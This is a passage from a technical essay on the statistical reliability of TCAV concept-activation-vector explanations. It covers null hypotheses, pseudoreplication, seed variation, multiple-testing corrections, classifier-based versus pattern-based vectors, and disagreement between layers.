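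### Why removal can mislead

Removing a concept still relies on a probe to find it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) challenges this reliance with proofs about the margin, which is the distance between a classifier's decision boundary and the nearest example.

Suppose a network's activations consist of two numbers, one for stripes and one for a savannah background, each 1 when the feature is present and −1 when it is absent. In the analyst's concept set, every striped picture happens to show savannah, and no reference picture shows either, so the two groups lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Stripes alone would separate them perfectly, but the difference of means and the widest-margin boundary both give the direction (0.71, 0.71), which weights stripes and savannah equally.

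Now the analyst deletes this direction from two photographs of zebras. The savannah photograph moves from (1, 1) to (0, 0), so it loses its background as well as its stripes, and either loss could explain a drop in the zebra score. The zoo photograph, at (1, −1), doesn't move because its activations are at a right angle to the deleted direction, so its stripes remain fully readable. On the original examples, however, no probe can now do better than chance, so the iterative procedure would stop as if it had removed the concept.

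Removing a concept can also fail to show that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a system in which two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Disabling either component alone changes nothing, because the other is sufficient, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 reveals its influence, because the output changes to 1. Large networks often have such backups, so an unchanged output after removing a concept is weak evidence that the concept is irrelevant.

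### Does sensitivity already answer the charge?

Defenders of TCAV can reply that most of this criticism applies to probes alone. TCAV goes beyond decoding because its sensitivity measures the effect of a small intervention on the activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the distinction, classing the question behind a plain probe as observational and the one behind TCAV as interventional. If a network encoded stripes but its zebra score did not depend on the stripes direction at all, the sensitivity would be zero for every zebra image, however accurate the probe.

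The reply answers the charge that TCAV confuses encoding with use, but a slope can't replace a removal experiment. Suppose the zebra score rises by 5 as the amount of stripes grows from 0 to 1, then stays level. For a zebra with an amount of 2, the slope is zero, so TCAV detects no positive influence, yet removing the stripes would lower the score by 5. TCAV can also make the opposite error, because its score can be high even when every slope is tiny.

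An analyst can check for both errors with little extra work by deleting the CAV from the activations of the zebra photographs, running the rest of the network, and recording how far the zebra score falls. The analyst should compare this drop with the drop from deleting vectors trained on sets of random pictures. A random direction in 100,000 dimensions would be too weak a control, because it usually carries almost none of the variation between images.

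Measuring a network's sensitivity to a CAV and deleting the CAV both use the direction that the probe supplied, so neither test corrects a bad vector. In the toy case, a network that recognised zebras only by the savannah would have a positive sensitivity to the "striped" CAV, and deleting that CAV would lower its score for zebras on the savannah. Both tests would wrongly indicate that the network uses stripes.

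## Which null hypothesis to use, and what counts as an independent repeat

Researchers have tested TCAV scores against several null hypotheses, and they disagree about what an analyst must repeat to confirm a result. Either choice can change which concepts pass, even with the same network and pictures.

### How the number of runs changes the verdict

Suppose the TCAV scores for "striped" average 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and those for random vectors average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20. With n runs in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.15²/n + 0.20²/n), or 0.25/√n. Welch's t is therefore 0.12 / (0.25/√n), or 0.48√n.

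| Runs in each group | Standard error | Welch's t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.079 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.046 | 2.6 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.011 | 10.7 | Practically zero |

The averages and spreads are the same in every row, but the concept fails with 10 runs and passes easily with 500, so an analyst could make it pass just by adding runs. At a threshold of 0.05, it starts to pass at about 19 runs. At the stricter threshold of 0.01 that Nicolson and colleagues used, it would narrowly fail with 30 runs, because the exact p-value is about 0.011.

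More data should make a real difference easier to detect, so the t-test itself is not at fault. But the difference may be small. The average score for "striped" is only 0.6 standard deviations above the average for random vectors. If the random scores are roughly normal, about 55% of random vectors score at least that far from 0.50. This percentage is the same whether there are 10 runs or 500, and few readers would guess it from a p-value near zero.

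A fairer comparison would treat random pictures the way the analyst treats the striped ones. The analyst could collect 100 random sets, each as large as the striped set, treat each as a pretend concept, and average its scores over the same reference draws. The 100 averages would form the null distribution. Extra runs would make each average more precise, but the p-value would depend on how many pretend concepts scored at least as far from neutral as the real one.

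### What each run repeats

In the usual procedure, every run draws new reference pictures but keeps the same concept set and the same trained network. If the three sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average score over n runs is

variance of the average = model variance + concept-set variance + (reference variance / n)

Only the last term shrinks as the analyst adds runs. Suppose the average varies with a standard deviation of 0.10 across equally good sets of striped pictures. With 500 runs, a reference standard deviation of 0.15 contributes a standard error of only 0.007, but the real standard error is still about 0.10, even before counting variation between models. An average of 0.62 is therefore 1.2 standard errors above 0.50, which gives a p-value of about 0.23.

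Using more reference pictures in each run has the same limit, even when the vector's variance falls as 1/N. To learn how much the choice of striped pictures matters, the analyst needs several separate sets of them.

Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives the example of a researcher who takes two blood samples from each rat. The sample size is still the number of rats, because samples from the same rat are not independent. The mistake is common even where guidelines are clear. In *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* (2018), Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò surveyed animal experiments in which researchers treated parents and measured their offspring. They found pseudoreplication in 46% of the studies and valid replication in 22%. The remaining 32% gave too little information to judge.

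What counts as a repeat also depends on the claim. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* explains that measuring one mouse many times can inflate false positives when the experiment is about a wider population. Similarly, a hospital testing whether its own diagnostic network relies on a concept, such as irregular heartbeats, can treat the network as fixed, but a researcher who claims that networks of this kind rely on the concept needs several trained networks. Even the hospital needs more than one set of concept examples, because its claim is about irregular heartbeats in general, not just the examples someone collected.

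### Shuffling the labels

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues replaced the t-test with a permutation test on the class score. They trained a new vector after each shuffle of the concept labels. The p-value was the share of the resulting scores that were at least as far from neutral as the score from the unshuffled labels.

They also replaced the gradient-based score. They moved each image's activations a fixed distance along the CAV and recorded the change in the class probability. The class score was the fraction of images whose probability did not fall, minus 0.5.

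The researchers argue that the t-test is unsuitable because the scores of shuffled vectors are not normally distributed and the test underestimates their variance. The most extreme case is a layer followed only by linear steps, where every vector scores exactly 0 or 1, as *E-TCAV* (2026) also shows. Suppose "striped" scores 1 in all 30 runs, while half of the random vectors score 1 and half score 0. Welch's t is about 5.5, so the concept easily passes the t-test. But every random vector is as far from 0.5 as the concept is, so the permutation test gives a p-value of 1.

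The shape of the distribution probably matters less than what the test compares. With hundreds of runs, an average is close to normal even when individual scores are not. The t-test measures how precisely the analyst knows the average, whereas the permutation test compares the concept with the full spread of meaningless vectors. That precision also depends on how the analyst trains the vectors. *E-TCAV* reports that differences between runs depend largely on the classifier, and that one method, SignalCAV, gave lower variance. Switching to a less variable method would raise t if the averages stayed the same.

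To measure false positives, Pfau and colleagues paired concepts with classes that seemed unrelated to them. They tested colours for the class "apron" and textures for "great white shark" in GoogleNet. TCAV with a t-test passed 100% of these controls, before and after a Bonferroni correction. Their own method passed 5% of the colour tests and 13% of the texture tests before correction, and none afterwards. They then combined each score with each test for the shark textures:

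| Test, before correction | Controls passed with the new score | Controls passed with the TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| Random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Changing the test had a larger effect than changing the score, but neither change was enough alone. An analyst who replaced the t-test but kept the ordinary TCAV score would still pass most of the controls.

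The percentages are also imprecise. All six are consistent with 15 tests each, such as three textures at five layers. If so, 13% is 2 out of 15, and the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 38%. Even that interval is too narrow, because tests of one texture at neighbouring layers are not independent.

A more serious limitation is that nobody showed the controls to be irrelevant. Pfau and colleagues say they had no ground truth and chose pairs that seemed unlikely to interact. But the network might use stripes as evidence against a shark, since sharks have fairly plain skin. A two-sided test should detect that influence, so some of the supposed false positives may have been real effects. The researchers considered using an untrained network, where the truth is known, but CAVs are often less accurate there, so a low false-positive rate might not carry over to trained networks.

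The label-shuffling test guarantees few false positives only under the hypothesis that the labels make no difference to the activations. That hypothesis is usually false, whether or not the network uses texture to recognise sharks, because striped and dotted pictures produce different activations in most useful image networks. A small p-value is evidence that the division into striped and dotted pictures is not arbitrary, but it does not prove that the network relies on texture to recognise sharks. This may partly explain the 60% in the table.

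Each way of modelling chance therefore supports a different conclusion:

| Null distribution or value | What a small p-value suggests |
|---|---|
| A fixed score of 0.5 | The average over reference draws is not neutral |
| Random pictures against random pictures | The concept scores differently from arbitrary sets of pictures |
| Shuffled concept labels | The division into concept and reference examples matters |
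| Random directions | The vector differs from an arbitrary direction in activation space |
| Copies of the network with random weights | The result depends on what the network learned |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report which null they chose, because different nulls test different claims. It also lists finer-grained nulls, such as resetting only some layers of the network or using a partly trained copy. Shuffled labels and fake concepts made of random pictures are the closest fit for testing whether "striped" matters to how the network classifies zebras.

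### Shuffling scores is a different test

A "permutation test" can also mean shuffling the finished TCAV scores. The analyst pools the concept scores and random scores, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and checks how often the difference between the group averages is at least as large as the original difference. This test does not assume that scores are normally distributed, but like the t-test, it treats every run as independent evidence.

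In the earlier example, the real difference is 0.12. With 10 runs in each group, shuffling the scores produces differences with a standard deviation of about 0.083, so the p-value is about 0.15. With 500 runs in each group, the standard deviation falls to about 0.012, and a difference of 0.12 would almost never occur. These p-values are nearly the same as those from Welch's test. Papers should therefore state whether they shuffled the labels of examples or the scores of runs.

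### When the same network is trained again

*Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* (Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistent TCAV results remain when a network is retrained. They trained a small convolutional network to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second windows from 84 electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings, each about a day long. The network reached an AUC of 0.976 on patients excluded from training.

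The researchers defined three concepts from the dataset's annotations: irregular timing between heartbeats, the share of abnormal beats, and the distance in time from a change of rhythm. They tested each concept at three layers, which made nine concept-layer pairs, and did 200 runs for each pair. Each run used up to 300 concept windows and 300 comparison windows. Their main test shuffled the runs' scores 10,000 times, so it has the run-count problem. But unlike in the usual TCAV procedure, each run also drew a new sample of concept windows from the pool.

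Irregular timing is part of what defines atrial fibrillation, so a CAV for timing might simply separate windows with the disease from windows without it. To control for this, the researchers rebuilt every CAV using only windows without atrial fibrillation. Six of the nine results kept their direction and significance. Of the other three, one reversed direction, one lost significance, and one became significant. The control removes the most obvious confound, but the CAVs could still reflect differences between patients or recording conditions.

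The researchers then trained four more copies of the network with different model seeds and repeated the controlled analysis on each. In the table, a plus sign means the concept raised the score for atrial fibrillation relative to random vectors, and a minus sign means the concept lowered the score. Brackets mark results that were not significant.

| Concept | Layer | Original model | Four retrained models | Published label |
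|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | + + + + | Replicates |
| Irregular timing | Middle | − | − + + (+) | Reversal |
| Irregular timing | Final | + | (−) + (−) + | Inconclusive |
| Abnormal beats | Early | + | + + + + | Replicates |
| Abnormal beats | Middle | − | − + + + | Reversal |
| Abnormal beats | Final | + | (−) + + + | Inconclusive |
| Distance from rhythm change | Early | + | − − − + | Reversal |
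| Distance from rhythm change | Middle | (−) | − − − − | Replicates |
| Distance from rhythm change | Final | − | (+) − + + | Reversal |

The published count is three pairs replicated, four reversed and two inconclusive. But the paper's rule requires a significant result in the same direction in all five models, and the original model's result for distance at the middle layer was not significant. Applying the rule strictly gives two replications, four reversals and three inconclusive results.

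The rule is also asymmetric, as Jennah and colleagues acknowledge. One significant disagreement with the original model is enough for a reversal, but a replication needs all five models to agree. If 90% of all possible training runs gave a concept a positive influence, five models would all agree on that direction only 59% of the time. Requiring two disagreements for a reversal would not change any of the four labels. Requiring three would leave abnormal beats at the middle layer and distance at the early layer as the only reversals.

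In the table, 39 of the 45 results are significant, as one would expect from a test that counts each of 200 runs as independent evidence. A score slightly above the baseline in one model and a score slightly below it in another could both be significant, and the pair would count as a reversal. Some of the reversals may therefore be near-neutral influences rather than strong ones that changed direction.

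The study shows that 200 runs on one network cannot reveal whether another training run would give the same answer. It covers only one small architecture, one dataset and five seeds, so it doesn't show how often reversals happen elsewhere. A reversal also doesn't prove that the original explanation was wrong for the original network, since the two networks may really use the concept differently.

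### Larger studies of model seeds

The best evidence on model seeds comes from language models, although it does not concern TCAV scores. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times with different seeds. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. They distinguish a claim about one trained model from a claim about the procedure that produced it.

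In one experiment they built systems on top of these models to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy was steady across the 25 models, at 62.6% with a variation of about 1.2 points, but measured gender bias varied widely. The correlation between the systems' gender preferences for occupations and the real gender statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Training the small classifier on top caused some of this variation, but the seed of the underlying model contributed a large part.

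Sellam and colleagues also showed how leaving out a source of variation distorts a p-value. To reduce the bias, they trained models on text with swapped pronouns, either from the beginning or only in an extra phase at the end. The correlation was about 0.06 lower when they used the swapped text from the beginning. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the models, the occupations, or both, with replacement.

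| What the researchers redrew | p-value |
|---|---|
| Models only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Models and occupations | 0.132 |

An analyst who treated the occupations as fixed would have reported a clear effect, but the effect was no longer significant when the analysis included both sources of chance. The same reasoning applies to CAVs, with concept sets in place of occupations.

Findings can be reliable even when results vary between seeds. When the researchers compared each original model with a copy of itself after the extra phase, the correlation fell by an average of 0.16 (p = 0.001). This pairing removed much of the variation between models.

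Some properties are also far more stable across training runs than others. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs of language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Probes for seven linguistic properties, including parts of speech and sentiment, gave largely consistent results across seeds. But the models agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten largest models also had sudden jumps in training loss and ended up performing worse than the rest.

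These results concern how well probes can decode a property, so they do not contradict the ECG study. Two networks may encode irregular timing equally well and still differ in how it affects their output. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that 40 to 60% of the most important interpretable units in text classifiers differed when the same model was trained with different random seeds. Stable probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation of the model's predictions is stable.

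### Correcting for concepts, layers and classes

An analysis of 20 concepts at 5 layers for 10 classes makes 1,000 tests. If the tests are valid and no concept is related to any class, an average of 50 will still pass at the 0.05 level. This average holds even if the tests are not independent. An analyst who looks at five layers and reports only the best one has still done five tests.

The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits only the false discovery rate, so it tolerates a few false positives in a long list of passes. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest position k at which

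p-value in position k ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.012, 0.021, 0.034, 0.20, 0.41, 0.63 and 0.88. At a threshold of 0.05, six pass without correction. Bonferroni lowers the threshold to 0.005, and two pass. Benjamini-Hochberg ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, sets a limit of 0.005 × k for the value at position k, and passes everything up to the last value that is within its limit. The fifth value (0.021) is below its limit of 0.025, but the sixth (0.034) is above its limit of 0.030 and the later values are far above theirs, so five pass.

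The difference grows with the number of tests. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 relations are real, and that a single uncorrected test would detect each of them 80% of the time. For independent tests with normally distributed statistics, the expected results are roughly these:

| Correction | Real relations found, out of 100 | False positives, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 45 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 39 | 2 |
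| Bonferroni | 10 | 0.05 |

Without correction, more than a third of the reported concepts would be false. Bonferroni would remove nearly all of those errors, along with 90% of the real relations. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for screening, when an engineer will check each concept on the list. Bonferroni is better for supporting a serious accusation, because Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate across the whole list, and any one concept on it may still be false. The usual guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg also requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way. An analyst cannot assume this for TCAV tests, because they share vectors and pictures.

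Under either correction, a permutation test needs enough shuffles to produce a p-value below the threshold. In *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2010), Phipson and Smyth show that if b of m shuffled results are at least as extreme as the real one, the correct p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.001996. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.002 for 25 tests and about 0.00192 for 26, so with more than 25 tests no concept can pass, however strong its influence.

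For 1,000 tests, Bonferroni would require at least 19,999 shuffles. Benjamini-Hochberg could work with 500, but no test would pass unless at least 40 did, because the smallest p-value that 500 shuffles can give, 0.0020, is above the limit for the first 39 ranks. Pfau and colleagues note that the number of shuffles must grow with the number of layers. They save time by stopping a test as soon as it can no longer pass.

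Their published formula divides b by m without adding 1, so it can give a p-value of zero. This hardly matters for one test, but with many tests, a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple testing. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each, where about 30 genes would have a p-value of zero even if none had any effect. In 1,000 concept tests with 500 shuffles each, about two would, provided that tied scores are rare.

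No correction for multiple tests can fix a p-value that treats dependent runs as independent evidence. A t-test with 500 runs can give p-values small enough to stay significant after a correction for millions of tests. That is why TCAV passed all of Pfau and colleagues' controls even after a Bonferroni correction. Jennah and colleagues applied Benjamini-Hochberg to their nine pairs, and significant results still reversed when they retrained the network.

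### What would settle the matter

To compare the tests fairly, researchers need concepts whose influence they can measure without a CAV. Pfau and colleagues built a dataset of such concepts by replacing the surfaces of clothes in small photographs with textures such as spirals and zigzags. A researcher can show a network the same shirt with a different texture and record how much the prediction changes. Pfau and colleagues used these changes to check their scores for individual images, but they measured false positives on the aprons and sharks, where the concepts' true influence was unknown.

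An experiment could settle this by giving some textures to every type of clothing equally often and tying others to particular types. The researchers would train 20 networks with different seeds, collect ten separate picture sets for each texture, and apply every test to every combination. Swapping textures on the same garments would show which textures affect each network's output. A valid test at 0.05 should pass the irrelevant textures about 5% of the time, whether the analyst does 30 runs or 500. If the t-test's rate rose steadily with the number of runs, its defenders would have to stop counting runs as evidence. If the rate stayed near 5%, the criticism would matter much less in practice than expected from the arithmetic.

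Training 20 networks would also give a more precise estimate of stability. If five out of five networks agree on the direction of an influence, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 57%, by the Wilson interval. If 20 out of 20 agree, the lower limit rises to 84%. Few researchers can afford to train a large language model 20 times, so most claims based on CAVs in such models will have to be limited to one trained network.

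## Whether a reliable vector measures the concept it is named after

A CAV for stripes can be accurate on unseen pictures, differ significantly from chance and keep its sign when researchers retrain the network, yet measure something other than stripes. These tests all rely on the pictures that the analyst labelled "striped", so they can show that those pictures differ consistently from the others, but not that stripes are the difference. Even with perfectly chosen pictures, the vector can point in the wrong direction because of how a classifier works.

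### Why the best classifier can point the wrong way

Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is the amount of stripes plus the brightness of the picture, and the second is the brightness alone:

a₁ = stripes + brightness

a₂ = brightness

| Picture | Stripes | Brightness | a₁ | a₂ | a₁ − a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, bright | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Striped, dark | 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
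| Plain, bright | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Plain, dark | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

A classifier with weights (1, −1) computes a₁ − a₂, which separates the two groups perfectly. But adding stripes to a picture changes only a₁, so the true direction of the concept is (1, 0). The CAV, (0.71, −0.71) after scaling, is 45 degrees away from that direction. The negative weight on a₂ only cancels out the brightness.

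The error can reverse an explanation. If the gradient of the zebra score is (1, 2), adding stripes raises the score, and the sensitivity along the true direction is 1. The sensitivity along the CAV is 0.71 − 1.42 = −0.71. If every zebra has this gradient, the TCAV score is 0 when it should be 1, and new reference pictures would give the same wrong score.

An accuracy cut-off would make matters worse. If brightness has a standard deviation of 5, a classifier that uses only the true direction is right about 54% of the time, because the variation in brightness hides the difference the stripes make. The analyst would discard the correct vector and keep the one 45 degrees off.

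For any two activations of which the concept moves only the first, the weights that leave the least noise are

w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −(covariance of the noise in a₁ and a₂) / (variance of the noise in a₂)

Correlated noise in the two activations therefore tilts the classifier's vector away from the concept's true direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proved that logistic regression and support vector machines favour low-noise directions over the true one. They also showed that multiplying one activation by 1,000 makes its weight in unpenalised logistic regression 1,000 times smaller, even though the concept now changes that activation 1,000 times as much.

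Their remedy is to reverse the regression. A classifier predicts the label from the activations, whereas their pattern-based CAV predicts each activation from the label:

pattern-based CAV = (covariance of activations and label) / (variance of label)

With yes-or-no labels, this is the difference between the two groups' means. In the example above, brightness is equally common in both groups, so it cancels out on average and leaves (1, 0).

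The difference of means points in the concept's direction on average, but it may need many examples to get close to that direction in a single draw. With 50 pictures in each group and a brightness standard deviation of 5, the difference in average brightness between the groups has a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the effect of stripes. An unlucky draw could give (0, −1), which is at a right angle to the concept. With 5,000 pictures in each group, the typical error is only about 5 degrees.

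### How large the error is in real networks

Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differed only in one concept, then subtracted one set of activations from the other to find the concept's true direction. They used skin photographs with and without an added timestamp, hand X-rays with and without extra brightness, and computer-generated birds with and without the one body part that defined their class. They then compared CAVs with these differences at all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16.

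The pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction at every layer in all three datasets, while vectors from support vector machines separated the examples better. The measure suits the difference of means, because the true direction is also a difference between activations. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a vector can separate examples well without pointing closely along the concept. It also shows that Wenkmann and Garreau's finding that different methods converge on very similar vectors does not always hold.

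Pahde and colleagues also used the bird dataset to test TCAV scores. Each bird's class depended on one part, such as the wings or beak, and the other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. They measured how far each score was from 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs reached the maximum distance of 0.5 on all three networks, while classifier-based CAVs fell short on two. But a score of 0 is as far from 0.5 as a score of 1, so this measure would not detect a vector that pointed exactly the wrong way.

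They also used the vectors to train networks to ignore unwanted clues. A network that has learned to associate timestamps with melanoma can unlearn this if further training penalises its sensitivity to a timestamp CAV, provided the CAV points in the right direction. The table shows the accuracy of one network, ResNet18, on clean images and on images that all contained the unwanted clue.

| CAV used for the correction | Timestamp: clean | Timestamp: all marked | Brightness: clean | Brightness: all brightened |
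|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 54% | 76% | 48% |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 59% | 74% | 73% |
| Pattern-based | 76% | 73% | 75% | 67% |

For the timestamp, the pattern-based CAV removed much more of the network's reliance on it, but performance on clean images fell by eight points. For brightness, the support vector machine did better. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the direction they removed for brightness may have been correlated with other useful signals. They recommend classifier weights for detecting whether a concept is present, as in a concept bottleneck model, and patterns when the direction matters, as in TCAV.

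### When two concepts occur together

The difference of means cancels brightness only if striped and plain pictures are equally bright on average. When the striped pictures all show savannah, as in the earlier toy case, collecting more of them doesn't separate stripes from savannah. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled when it also responds to a concept other than the one it is named after.

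They studied entanglement by training networks on three versions of Elements, their synthetic dataset of shapes. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be other colours. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together. The researchers trained several CAVs for each concept and compared them by average cosine similarity. The similarity between "red" and "triangle" was not positive in the first version, slightly positive in the second, and almost as high in the third as the similarity between different CAVs for "red".

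Even the slight association in the second version changed the explanation. The class "striped triangles" depends only on texture and shape. In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores for this class across several layers. In the second version, "red" also scored high.

Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the score for "red" was misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. That shows the network could recognise striped triangles that weren't red, but it doesn't rule out that the network used red as extra evidence. Every red shape in that dataset was a triangle, so relying partly on red would have caused no errors. A better test would compare the network's output for the striped-triangle class on a striped red square and a striped blue square. If the output were higher for the red square, the network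 was using colour.

### What the concept is compared with

In the similarity matrices, CAVs for concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue, also often had negative cosine similarities. Nicolson and colleagues take this to mean that the network has learned that a red object cannot be blue, so the CAV for "red" also represents "not blue" and "not green".

The reference set alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose each picture shows one object, and red, green and blue each have their own separate activation. The activations average (1, 0, 0) over the red pictures and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) over a random reference set. Subtracting the reference average gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) for red and (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) for blue. These two vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.5, even though the network keeps the colours separate. The negative values arise because the reference set contains the other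 colours.

The reference set had an even larger effect in the melanoma classifier. When Nicolson and colleagues replaced the random reference images with images that lacked the clinical feature, the probes became more accurate, but features with opposite meanings often had the most similar vectors. The CAV for regular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular blood vessels and zero or negative similarity with all the others. This pattern disappeared with random reference images. The researchers suspect the shared reference set caused it, and concluded that the vectors did not represent the features they were named after.

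For example, suppose one activation measures whether blood vessels are visible and another measures how regular they are. Lesions without visible vessels are at (0, 0), those with regular vessels at (2, 1), and those with irregular vessels at (2, −1). If the reference set consists of lesions without visible vessels, the CAVs for regular and irregular vessels point along (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Both mostly measure whether vessels are visible. Subtracting the irregular group's activations from the regular group's gives (0, 2), which measures only regularity.

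The two real vectors had a similarity of only 0.11, much lower than in this example, so they were far from identical. But an analyst who expected "regular" and "irregular" to be opposites would have misread both scores. The name of a CAV should therefore include what the concept was compared with, such as "regular vessels, compared with no visible vessels".

### One model, two collections of pictures

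The choice of image collection can change an entire explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with labelled photographs from ADE20k and from Pascal. One of their methods identified labelled objects whose presence predicted the classifier's output. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For a cornfield, only the Pascal explanation included "dog" among its main concepts.

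They also tested a method that labels individual units of the network with the concept that activates them most strongly. The two collections produced very different labels for about half of 123 units (the paper gives both 60 and 69). One unit was labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. A unit can respond to several concepts, but only seven of the 69 units responded strongly to both of their labels.

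The effect on CAVs was just as large. In the earlier comparison of 32 concepts, the average cosine similarity between vectors with the same name was below 0.1, and the highest was 0.27, for "ceiling". The layer had 512 activations, and about 95% of pairs of random directions in 512 dimensions have a similarity between −0.09 and 0.09, so the average pair of vectors was hardly more alike than two random directions could be.

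Some of this disagreement may come from the classifiers rather than from what the pictures show. Ramaswamy and colleagues used logistic regression, which tilts each vector to cancel the noise in its own collection. In the two-activation example, brightness added the same amount to a₁ and a₂, and the best weights were (1, −1). Suppose the main noise in a second collection comes from camera distance, which raises a₁ and lowers a₂ by the same amount. The best weights are then (1, 1), at a right angle to the first vector, even though stripes move only a₁ in both collections. Researchers could repeat the comparison with differences of means to find out how much of the disagreement remains.

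They recommend choosing concept pictures that resemble the model's training data. To measure the resemblance, they devised a test that keeps the network's features but retrains its last layer to copy the original predictions, using images from only one collection. The retrained network matched the original 75.7% of the time with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. Neither collection contained enough information to reproduce the network's decisions, even with all of its features available, and an explanation limited to a few named concepts would normally do worse.

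### Where the concept appears in the picture

In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid, with one group of numbers for each region of the image. A CAV can be split up in the same way. Nicolson and colleagues calculate the length of the part that belongs to each region:

spatial norm of a region = √(sum of the squared CAV entries for that region)

Regions with a norm near zero contribute almost nothing to the sensitivity. If the norms are large only on the left, the CAV means "stripes on the left".

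The researchers deliberately built such vectors from concept examples with stripes or triangles on only one side. They tested them on a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left". The CAVs for left-hand stripes and left-hand triangles had high TCAV scores for this class, while the scores for the right-hand versions often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. An analyst whose striped pictures all happened to show stripes on the right could wrongly conclude that the network does not use stripes.

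In the melanoma classifier, the vector for dark borders had its largest norms along the top of the image, so it mostly measured dark borders at the top. Randomly flipping the images evened out the norms only slightly. Spatial norms should also be calculated for each CAV separately, because an average over many runs can look uniform even when individual vectors have their largest norms in different places.

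### When layers disagree

A concept's score can also depend on the layer, as in the case of "cross" in Elements. Nicolson and colleagues derived the conditions under which CAVs from two layers would be equivalent. If f is the part of the network between the layers, moving along the first CAV, v₁, must always have the same effect as moving along the second, v₂:

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every a

They proved that this requires f to be linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly each time the activations move by v₁. A trained network is very unlikely to meet this condition. In ResNet-50, even a vector optimised to match the "striped" CAV from the neighbouring layer left some error, although ordinary CAVs matched better than random ones.

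TCAV does not need exact equivalence, because two layers give the same score whenever their sensitivities have the same signs. But the signs often differ. Across concepts and classes in Elements, the mean agreement score was 0.841, close to the ImageNet figure, and 23% of the values were 0.5 or lower. In the melanoma classifier, the concept "ruler" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at a later layer. The two probes differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so accuracy was no guide to which layer to trust.

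*E-TCAV* proposes a remedy in two parts. The analyst computes each CAV as a difference of means and, for the last block of the network, reports only the score from the penultimate layer, just before the final linear step. This also saves computing time. The paper measures how well this score represents an earlier layer by

agreement = 1 − |score at the earlier layer − score at the penultimate layer|

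averaged over concepts. These are the results for ResNet-50 on skin lesions and on ImageNet animals, from the latest layer to the earliest:

| Layer | Skin lesions, difference of means | Skin lesions, support vector machine | Animals, difference of means | Animals, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 4.1 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 4.0 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
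| 3.5 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 3.4 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The remedy works well for skin lesions but not for animals, where the only concept was stripes. An agreement of 0.24 means the scores differed by 0.76 on average, so the penultimate layer would have given nearly the opposite answer. *E-TCAV* recommends support vector machines in such cases, although their agreement was also poor at the earliest layers. Agreement can be poor even close to the penultimate layer. In another network, DenseNet121, the nearest layer had an agreement of only 0.20 on one face dataset when the difference of means was used.

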